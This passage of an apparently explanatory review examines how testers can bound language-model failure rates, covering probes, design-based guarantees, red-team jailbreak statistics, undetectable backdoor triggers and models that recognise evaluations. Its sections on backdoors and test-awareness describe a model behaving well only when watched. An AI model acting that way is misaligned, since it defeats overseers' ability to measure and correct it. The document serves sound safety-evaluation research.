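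They also tested the new method on rare events, in which a neuron's total exceeds a fixed threshold, using networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the event's probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method had a typical error below 30% at probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller still.

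The method's accuracy falls as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. Training is a bigger obstacle, because it gives the weights structure that the method doesn't track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. When ARC announced a contest to improve its methods, it wrote that good white-box estimates for trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models". The contest began with random networks, and its second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used networks 16 layers deep.

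These methods estimate an average over a stated distribution D, so even a perfect one wouldn't usually reveal p\*. It could if the model's answers were deterministic and D made all N prompts equally likely. Then μ would be the number of failing prompts divided by N, and a proof that μ is below 1/N would show that no prompt fails. For 20-token prompts, the tester would have to prove that μ is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an estimate wouldn't be enough.

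In *Low Probability Estimation*, which predates the 2026 result, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi argues that choosing D is a serious problem. He describes a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is extremely hard to factor. Any distribution the tester writes down will give the correct factors almost no probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate under D will be almost zero. ARC accepts that it needs a better method for such cases. Reading the weights could show a tester that a trigger exists even if she couldn't write it down. But she would have to understand the part of the network that checks the factors, and its designer might have disguised it.

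Matolcsi also gives an example where the uncertainty is about what users write. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the model fails on 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the failure rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The model's weights may contain no information about how often the properties occur together.

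### Probes and the problem of measuring them

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Srivastava analyses a probe that detects whether a prompt has activated a hidden trigger. Write π for the share of deployment prompts that activate it. The probe's sensitivity, α₁, is the probability that it fires when the trigger is active, and its specificity, α₀, is the probability that it stays silent when the trigger is not. The probe then fires on a share of prompts

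q = α₁π + (1 − α₀)(1 − π) = γπ + (1 − α₀), where γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1.

This is the formula for an imperfect judge in different notation. Solving it for π gives the debiased estimate

π = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the trigger is active in 10% of prompts, the probe fires on 18% of them, and the formula gives π = (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 29,000 deployment prompts are enough to estimate π to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the model fails only when the trigger is active, an upper bound on π is also an upper bound on μ in deployment.

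Srivastava's theorem goes further and estimates the average loss in deployment, πℓ₁ + (1 − π)ℓ₀, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the average losses with and without the trigger. If a failure costs 1 and a harmless answer 0, this is the failure rate. According to the theorem, an error of at most ε_R with probability 1 − η requires

18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from evaluation. For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence and γ = 0.8, that is about 1.5 million of each.

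The theorem is wrong as stated because its estimates of ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are biased, and taking more samples doesn't remove the bias. The estimates combine the average loss on prompts where the probe fired with the average on the others, without accounting for how many prompts are in each group. In the example above, suppose the model always fails when the trigger is active and never otherwise, so the true failure rate is 0.1. The average loss is 0.5 where the probe fired and 0.012 where it didn't. From these averages, Srivastava's formulas give ℓ₁ = 0.56 and ℓ₀ = −0.05, and an estimated failure rate of 0.012.

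Weighting each group by its size removes the bias, but estimating ℓ₁ then requires dividing by the trigger's frequency, so rare triggers need more samples. If the tester already has judged answers to deployment prompts, she can average the verdicts instead of using the probe, and about 18,000 verdicts give the same accuracy. A probe is more useful for checking large numbers of prompts whose answers nobody has judged.

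The method also assumes that the tester knows the probe's sensitivity and specificity. To measure sensitivity, she needs prompts that activate the trigger, which are what she is trying to find. She could plant triggers in copies of the model and measure the probe on those, but she would then have to assume that an unknown trigger looks similar inside the network. Suppose she believes the sensitivity is 0.9, but the probe never detects the real trigger. If that trigger is active in 10% of prompts, the probe fires on 9% of all prompts, all false alarms, and the formula gives −1.25%, so she would conclude that there is no trigger.

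A small error in the assumed specificity can also obscure a rare trigger, much as a judge's false alarms obscure rare failures. Like the other averages, π gives no information about the worst prompt outside those that users send.

### Guarantees by design

A developer can also limit which prompts reach the model or what its outputs can do, so that she doesn't need to know p\* over all prompts.

Suppose a clinic offers a model that advises patients when to see a doctor. Patients enter information only from menus, choosing one of 12 symptoms, one of five age groups, one of four durations and one of two languages. The system starts a new conversation each time, so there are 12 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 480 possible prompts. If the developer removes the randomness from the model's answers, she can send each prompt once and have a doctor judge the answer. If all 480 answers pass, she knows that p\* = 0 under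 that doctor's judgement.

If the answers stay random, she can send each prompt 299 times, for 143,520 queries in all. A prompt with a failure probability above 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing 299 clean answers, so a completely clean result certifies, with 95% confidence, that p\* is at most 1%. She doesn't need to correct for testing 480 prompts, because a false certificate requires the worst prompt to produce 299 clean answers, and that alone has less than a 5% chance.

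Limiting the prompts enough to test them all makes the model much less useful, since the developer could store 480 approved answers instead. If she adds a box where patients can type 20 tokens, the number of possible prompts rises to 4.8 × 10¹⁰², too many to test exhaustively.

A developer can instead restrict the model's actions, which leaves users free to write anything. Suppose an assistant can request bank transfers, but a separate program rejects any transfer above £50. The probability of a transfer above £50 is then zero for every prompt of any length, as long as the program works and the model has no other way to move money. The developer has to verify only a few lines of code. But someone could still trick the assistant into making a hundred transfers of £50, unless the program also limits the daily total. If the output itself is dangerous, the developer can block it directly. For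 example, Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a specific token could filter it out.

For more complicated outputs, the system can require a proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, which lets a computer run programs from untrusted sources. For example, a model that writes software to control a valve must also write a formal proof that the pressure will never exceed a limit. A small program checks each step of the proof and rejects the software if any step is invalid. The tester doesn't have to find hidden triggers that make the model write dangerous software, because the checker examines that software too.

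This guarantee covers every prompt, but only for the property in the proof. The developer has to trust the checker and the equations that describe the valve and the pressure. If the model can't find a proof, the user gets no software, even if the software would have been safe.

### Scale and the definition of harm

Sceptics point out that none of these methods has verified a large language model as a whole. Kezins and colleagues skip everything before the last layer, the certified radius of Chen and colleagues covers only a few tokens, and ARC's method doesn't yet work for trained networks. Supporters of design-based guarantees can reply that they don't need to verify the whole model, because a payment limit, for example, works the same way however large the model is. This reply is convincing for an agent whose actions all pass through a few controlled channels, but not for a chatbot whose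 words may themselves be harmful.

Before anyone can prove that a chatbot avoids harm, someone has to define harm precisely. Kezins and colleagues say that harmful behaviour has no natural definition in terms of strings of text, so they used a region around known examples. Understanding the network's mechanisms wouldn't supply the definition either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on such mechanisms, notes that the methods help to verify and control behaviour but don't directly address which behaviour to specify. It also leaves open how far to trust an explanation of a network when several explanations fit the same behaviour.

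Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define the property. For example, a developer could define code as buggy if GPT-4 outputs "yes" when asked whether it contains bugs. This makes the property precise, because GPT-4 is a mathematical function, but a verifier would then have to analyse two large models instead of one.

By this definition, p\* is also zero under the judge model if the system releases only answers that the judge approves. This guarantee is too easy to obtain, because the judge can wrongly approve harmful answers. Finding the worst of those answers is the original problem again, with the judge as the model under test. A limit on bank transfers avoids this problem because what it forbids can be defined exactly in a short program.

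## Whether real failures can be found by search

No current method verifies a whole chatbot, so developers still rely on red teams to attack it. The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how the model's failures are arranged. If prompts that nearly cause failures surround those that do, a skilled attacker can work towards a failure far faster than random sampling would find one, so an unsuccessful search is evidence that few failures exist. If the failures are isolated, as in the hidden-prompt argument, searching is no better than guessing, and an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of this.

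### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Suppose that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that one prompt in a million drawn from D makes it fail, so μ = 10⁻⁶. A tester who draws prompts at random needs a million queries on average to find a failure, and many more to measure μ. After n draws, the standard error of her estimate, as a fraction of μ, is

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)),

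so a relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ draws.

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, is much cheaper if she can score each answer by how close the model came to failing. It works like this:

1. Draw N prompts from D, score the answers and keep the tenth of the prompts with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
2. Copy the survivors until there are N prompts again. Make small random changes to each copy, and accept a change only if the new prompt still passes the threshold. (A further rule keeps the prompts in the proportions they would have under D.)
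3. Keep the highest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, raise the threshold to match, and repeat.
4. When the threshold reaches actual failure, multiply together the shares that passed each level.

Six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, give a probability of 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the prompts at each level are independent, each level adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. Six levels add 54/N, so a relative error of 10% requires N = 5,400 queries per level, or 32,400 in all. The table shows how many queries the same accuracy requires with other numbers of levels.

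| Levels | Share that passes each level | Queries in the ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 32,000 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 31,000 |

The exact choice of levels matters little once there are enough of them. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) reports similar efficiency when the share of samples that reach the next level is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3.

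Real runs need more queries, because prompts copied from the same survivor resemble each other and so provide less information. For a probability of one in a million, *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) puts the method's advantage over plain sampling at about 800-fold, which means about 125,000 queries. A single run can also be far from the true value. In an example from *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), the true probability was 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average of 100 runs was close, at 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the standard deviation between runs was 74%.

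### Scores that lead towards a failure

The saving comes entirely from the score. If every harmless answer scores 0 and every failure scores 1, the tester can't pick out a top tenth, because all the harmless answers tie. The only threshold she can use is failure itself, which leaves her with plain random sampling, the first row of the table.

A score can also lead the tester to some failures and away from others. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, point out that when failures lie in several separate regions, the samples can get trapped in one part of the space and give a wrong estimate. For example, suppose scores rise gradually towards one small group of failing prompts, while a much larger group has no such slope around it. The early thresholds will discard the prompts near the larger group, so the final estimate will cover only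 the smaller one, and nothing in the results will show the tester that the larger group was missed.

Some faults of language models can be measured by degree. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied answers that run on far too long and answers that repeat themselves. Every answer has a length, so even an acceptable one shows how close the prompt came to the limit. They tested ten models with downloadable weights on both faults, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 queries. That is too few to measure very rare events precisely. In the ideal case, 200 queries split over two levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, leave a relative error of 42% on a probability of 1%, compared with 70% for plain sampling. They generated the prompts by a fixed random procedure,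 and they intend the probabilities for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will see these faults.

Harmful instructions are harder to score, because one refusal looks much like another. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities has a better signal, because they can see when a change to the prompt raises the failure probability p(x) from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, even if both prompts draw only refusals. *SCARCE* (2026) applies splitting to jailbreaks and derives the intermediate levels from the data.

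A tester with white-box access can search the model's activations instead of its prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this for Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often small transformers output rare tokens. For the rarest tokens, searches over prompts often found no prompt that produced the token, and so returned an estimate of zero. Splitting works better on activations because they vary continuously. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the earlier activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method draws its activations from a fitted distribution, so a poor fit will bias the result.

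### What a failed campaign proves

Human red-teamers don't follow an algorithm with a known error, so the evidence from their failures has to come from their record. Kaur measures it with two success rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

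(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates, which don't describe any actual red team.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed campaigns | Evidence in bits | Odds shift towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 15.85 | 59,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 to 1 |
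| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 0 | none |

One failed campaign of the first kind gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. In the last row, the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so its failure gives no evidence about whether the model is safe. An attack success rate gives only q₁, so a reader can't tell from it alone which row applies.

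To measure q₁, a laboratory must test how often the team breaks a positive control, a reference model that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their teams break them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model whose risk is already known to be acceptable.

The number of controls limits the evidence that a failed campaign can provide. If a team breaks 20 out of 20 unsafe models, q₁ is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence. If q₀ is zero, the team can then count on the next failed campaign to shift the odds by a factor of only about 7, however long the campaign lasted. Counting each prompt as a trial doesn't help, because the whole campaign is one trial. Kaur requires a replication to start fresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Controls also provide evidence only about failures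 like their own. Breaking 20 models with ordinary weaknesses doesn't show that the team could find a trigger protected by cryptography.

### Estimating what a search has missed

When a search finds failures, how often the same ones recur can be used to estimate how many remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. In 2018, Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. He treated each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as a trapped animal.

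Suppose that kind i turns up with probability rᵢ on each independent draw. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n draws is n·rᵢ·(1 − rᵢ)^(n−1). If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the average value of f₁/n is therefore

Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)^(n−1),

which is also the probability that draw number n reveals a kind that the first n − 1 draws missed. If 10,000 random prompts reveal 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of those appeared only once, the next prompt has about a 0.12% chance of revealing a new kind.

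The estimate applies only to further draws from the same distribution. A red-teamer who changes her approach draws from a different one, and may immediately find new kinds of failure. If testing finds no failures, f₁ is 0 and so is the estimate, so the tester has to use the rule of three instead. Applying the estimate to language models also requires deciding when two failures are of the same kind, which is harder for harmful answers than for crashes at a particular line of code.

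The remaining kinds take more and more testing to find. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on nearly 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each further batch of new bugs, even one of the same size, required multiplying the number of machines again. Faults that occur at widely different rates would produce this pattern. If ten faults each occur about once in 1,000 inputs, ten once in 10,000 and ten once in 100,000, each group takes ten times as much testing to find as the one before. If language model failures follow the same pattern, a red team that has stopped finding new ones may need ten times as much testing to find the next group.

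### What red teams have found

The most direct comparison of random and skilled search comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. The group tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks built from 67 known techniques. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

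| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attempts succeeded 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. On these two models, the domains where the expert did best were also those where random attempts did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than uncovering different ones. Failures on these models are not isolated. But the random attempts used techniques that other people had already found to work, so the comparison understates the advantage of search over truly random prompts.

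The zeros are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, 1,000 random attempts without a success show that at most 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. With more than 10⁸ combinations, 300,000 could still work. The judge also missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised in a validation sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and fail the test for universality. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they consider particularly effective against the best-defended models.

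Other sources report how long a break took. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused all their direct harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with developers, reported times for breaking two leading systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, describes a later AISI test. The longest search is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), where red-teamers attacked an Anthropic model guarded by classifiers.

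| Target | Source | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Struppek and colleagues | 15, 45 and 150 minutes for three attacks | Each worked on 98–100% of requests in every domain |
| First of two leading systems | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
| Second system, released six months later | AISI | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
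| OpenAI's newest chatbot, spring 2026 | The Star | About 6 hours | Hacking advice |
| Early model guarded by classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | More than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average failure rate on direct requests was close to zero, so a benchmark of those requests would have found almost no failures. But its p\* was close to 1, because 15 minutes of work was enough to make it answer almost anything.

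Each time in the table comes from one campaign, so it partly reflects chance. Suppose the time to break a model varies like the waiting time for a random event. If two models were equally robust, the later one would then take at least 40 times as long to break in about 2% of comparisons. AISI found a gap of about that size, so the difference is probably real, although AISI chose the pair to illustrate progress. Differences between developers are also large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of AISI's red team says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

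Some prompts may have worked during the 3,000 hours, because the standard for success was a single strategy that drew answers to most of the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic opened a later version of the system to the public in February 2025, about 3,700 hours of attacks produced one universal jailbreak. The versions differed, so the second result doesn't contradict the first, but it shows that a few thousand hours without a success are weak evidence that the next few thousand will also fail.

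In a public competition held in 2025, attackers made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Using data from this competition, AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes robustness mostly to developers' effort on defences. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method that produces them for the best-defended systems.

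This record supports the view that skilled search can find failures, at least for the models tested so far. It can't show whether isolated failures also exist, because it includes only failures that somebody found.

### The argument that any guardrail can be broken

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

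The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a checker could prove, for some forbidden prompt x and a large number n, that every program that prints x is longer than n bits. Someone could then write a short program that runs through all possible proofs until it finds one like this, and prints its x. That program needs to contain only n and some fixed instructions, so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts what the checker proved. The checker can therefore never prove such a statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

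The argument shows that some facts about the length of programs that print a prompt are unprovable. It doesn't show that we can't prove whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a guardrail, so Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite, and no prompt gets past it. The clinic's menu is a more useful counterexample, since a developer can test all 480 possible prompts. The proof would need a further premise about systems that must answer a wide range of free text to support NIST's conclusion.

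NIST's conclusion may still be true of today's chatbots, but AISI's record is better evidence for it than the proof is. Even a valid proof would show only that a working prompt exists, not how many there are or how hard one is to find. NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates and preparation for quick recovery, with the aim of making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have.

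### Whether a red team can certify the attacker's cost

If p\* is close to 1 for every current chatbot, measuring the attacker's effort is more useful than estimating p\* more precisely. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per success as the average effort spent on each request divided by the share of requests that succeed. If an attacker makes 20 attempts per request and gets answers to 40% of the requests, each success takes 50 attempts. Dividing this figure by the one for the same model without defences shows by what factor the defences increase the attacker's effort.

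The result of a search depends on which attacks it includes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes counting every request on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. Two variants that each succeed on 40% of requests may together succeed on 40% to 80%, so a figure based on one variant can considerably overstate the effort an attacker needs.

Timm and colleagues spent an average of $58 on random attempts for each universal jailbreak they found in Grok 4.5, and $278 for each one in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak, allowing for some being near-copies of each other. For cyberattacks on Grok, the first measure gives $24 and the second gives $206 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

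Neither formula works when no attempt succeeds, because both would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues therefore use the rule of three for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If at most 0.3% of random combinations are universal jailbreaks, an attacker has to try at least 333 combinations on average. They convert a bound of this kind into a dollar cost and write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists.

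That wording is too strong, because the calculation bounds the average cost, and a particular attacker may spend less. If the true share is exactly 0.3%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within the first 333 attempts and a 5% chance of succeeding within the first 17, which would cost about $700. The published limit is also the same for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, even though the formula depends on each model's price per query, so it can't be used to rank those models.

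More importantly, the bound applies only to an attacker who combines this toolkit's techniques at random. If expertise raised the success rate on Claude or GPT by a factor of 26, as it did on Gemini, the bound would fall to about $550. The expert's 500 attempts on those models also failed, which is some evidence against such an increase. But one person designed all 500 without tailoring them to any model, so by Kaur's rule they count as closer to one trial than to 500. FAR.AI itself says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

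A red team could properly certify how long a model resists attack by repeating whole campaigns. To show that an attacker with seven hours has at most a 5% chance of breaking a model, it would need 59 independent seven-hour campaigns, all unsuccessful, or 413 hours of work. The result would apply to attackers drawn from the same pool as the red-teamers. It limits only the average success rate over that pool, and the success rate of the best attacker in the world may be as far from that average as p\* is from μ.

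An attacker who already has a working prompt needs the least effort, only one or a few queries. The 15-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro reused a jailbreak published for the previous model. A red team that breaks a model in six hours shows that six hours can be enough. If the team fails, its result can set a lower limit on the effort needed only for attackers who search the same way and know no more than the team did.

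## Whether tested behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

The bounds on μ and the forecasts from the tail apply in deployment only if test prompts come from the same source as users' prompts and the model responds to both in the same way.

These two requirements reduce to one. Let the prompt x include everything the model reads, such as the system prompt, the conversation so far, the date and any tool outputs. If the developer releases the same model it tested, release changes only how often each x occurs, not the probability of failure p(x). A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test is responding to something in x that appears in tests but not in real use. The same mathematics therefore covers both an unfamiliar kind of user and a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

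### A trigger that is rare in tests

Srivastava considers a trigger, not necessarily planted by anyone, that is rare in test prompts but common in deployment prompts. In one example, very few of a self-driving car's test drives involve snow, but its eventual owner drives only in a snowy region.

Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and let π, as before, be the share of deployment prompts that do. Let g be the model's average loss on prompts with the trigger minus its average loss on prompts without it. If a failure has a loss of 1 and a harmless answer has a loss of 0, then a model that always fails when the trigger is present and never fails when it is absent has g = 1.

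For a passive tester, Srivastava uses the two-point method of the statistician Lucien Le Cam. The method takes two models that produce nearly the same test results but behave very differently in deployment, and shows that no estimator can be right about both. Here one model is safe and the other fails on the trigger:

1. The two models answer alike on every prompt without the trigger, and a random test prompt lacks it with probability 1 − ε.
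2. All n test prompts lack it with probability (1 − ε)^n. The tester's record then fits both models equally well.
3. In deployment, the two models' average losses differ by πg.
4. If the models are equally likely and the record fits both, her estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses at least half the time. It is then off by at least πg/2.

On at least one of the two models, her expected error is therefore at least

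(πg/4) · (1 − ε)^n.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test prompts and half of all deployment prompts, and g = 1. After 1,000 queries, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

The bound in Step 4 is half as large as it could be, because it ignores the error of an estimate on the correct side of the midpoint. Whatever the tester answers, her errors on the two models add up to at least πg, as in the hidden-prompt argument. Averaging these errors directly gives a bound of (πg/2)(1 − ε)^n, or about 0.23 in the example. A tester who sent no queries and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25, so 1,000 queries help very little.

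| Queries | Chance that no test prompt contains the trigger | Srivastava's bound | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.113 | 0.226 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| 30,000 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 0.00001 |

Srivastava leaves open how close a tester can come to the bound. For this pair of models, the lowest expected error a tester can guarantee, whichever model is being tested, is 0.2375. She achieves it by reporting 0.5 after a failure and 0.2375 after a clean result.

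A certificate for μ can be correct here and still mislead. After 1,000 clean queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on μ under the test distribution. The bound holds for the unsafe model, which fails on only 0.01% of test prompts but will fail on half of its users' prompts. If the tester knew that no prompt was more than 5,000 times as common in deployment as in her test, she could multiply her bound by 5,000. To certify a deployment failure rate of at most 1%, she would then need about 1.5 million clean queries, as well as some reason to believe the figure of 5,000.

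### Testers who choose their prompts

A red-teamer doesn't have to draw prompts from the test distribution. If she thinks of snow, she can test in snow. To defeat her, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random. A hash function, which turns each prompt into a number that looks random, assigns every prompt a value between 0 and 1, and a prompt is a trigger if its value is below ε. However cleverly the tester picks her next prompt, it has a chance ε of being a trigger, so n queries find one with probability at most nε. By Yao's principle, her worst-case expected error is then at least

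(εg/4) · (1 − nε).

With the same ε, g and n as before, this is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound. Because the triggers are scattered at random, users can't pick them out any more than the tester can. Whatever prompts users send, a share ε will be triggers on average, so the safe and unsafe models differ in deployment by only about εg. A tester who guessed that the model was safe would be wrong by about one in 10,000. The theorem therefore gives a developer little reason to worry unless one failure in 10,000 is already too many.

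### A secret on the deployment side

The large gap returns if deployment prompts contain the trigger for a reason the tester can't discover. Srivastava builds such a case from a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each prompt consists of two strings, u and v, and the model fails only if f(v) = u. If the strings are 256 bits long and the tester picks them at random, this happens with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Someone who holds the key can calculate a matching v for any u, and can therefore make every deployment prompt a trigger. In that case π = 1, yet a tester with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of telling the unsafe model from a safe one.

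The result also requires that the tester can't compute f. If she could, she would pick any v, calculate u = f(v), send the pair and see a failure on her first query. Srivastava considers this condition reasonable when the check sits inside the model's weights, but not when the model calls a public service to run the check. A white-box tester who extracted f from the weights could also build triggers at will.

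Missing information is enough to produce the large gap, even without cryptography, though Srivastava calls the gap a computational phenomenon. Suppose a model fails only if the prompt opens with a secret password of 20 tokens, and every deployment prompt opens with it. A tester without the password has to guess among 10¹⁰⁰ strings, so her worst-case expected error is again almost ½, however much computing power she has. A company's confidential system prompt could act as such a password without any ill intent. If the company puts it before every conversation, all users' prompts begin with text that no outside tester has seen.

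In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a trigger that only they know how to use. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box tester can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. Neither this theorem nor Srivastava's implies that ordinary training produces such triggers, and Srivastava acknowledges this. The theorems matter most to someone buying a model from a seller they don't trust.

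### How far benchmarks are from real prompts

Kaur measured how closely prompts in the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench resemble what people type, by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure compared the words in two prompts, giving rare words more weight, and the other compared the prompts' embeddings.

| Average similarity | By words | By embeddings |
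|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled real queries. But by two other distance measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that using both benchmarks doesn't show what deployment looks like, because they sample narrow, partly overlapping regions of attack prompts.

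The comparison leaves out real attackers, the users who matter most for severe harms. LMSYS-Chat-1M records ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks should differ from that. The benchmark might still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about how close the resemblance is, because no large public collection of real attacks exists, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

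A similarity score also doesn't give the tester ε or π. Two prompts that share almost no words can have the same p(x), and the rewording experiments found close paraphrases with very different values. Kaur's measurements show that we can't assume that test and deployment match, but they don't show how wrong a certificate would be.

### Models that suspect a test

The difference between test and deployment is harder to remove when a model recognises tests, because the tester has to hide every sign of the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), treats a model's ability to tell tests from deployment separately from its propensity to do so. A model might make the distinction when asked but never raise it otherwise.

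Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes AISI tests in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure isn't comparable with the 80%, because considering the possibility is weaker than concluding it. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are under test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

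None of these figures shows that the models behaved differently when they recognised a test. But if a model does, the recognition rate indicates how far a test can underestimate its failure rate. Suppose a model fails at rate r on prompts it takes for real use and never on prompts it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of test prompts, then ε = 0.2 and the test measures a failure rate of 0.2r. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in deployment is r, five times the measured rate. At 96% recognition, the deployment rate would be 25 times the measured rate.

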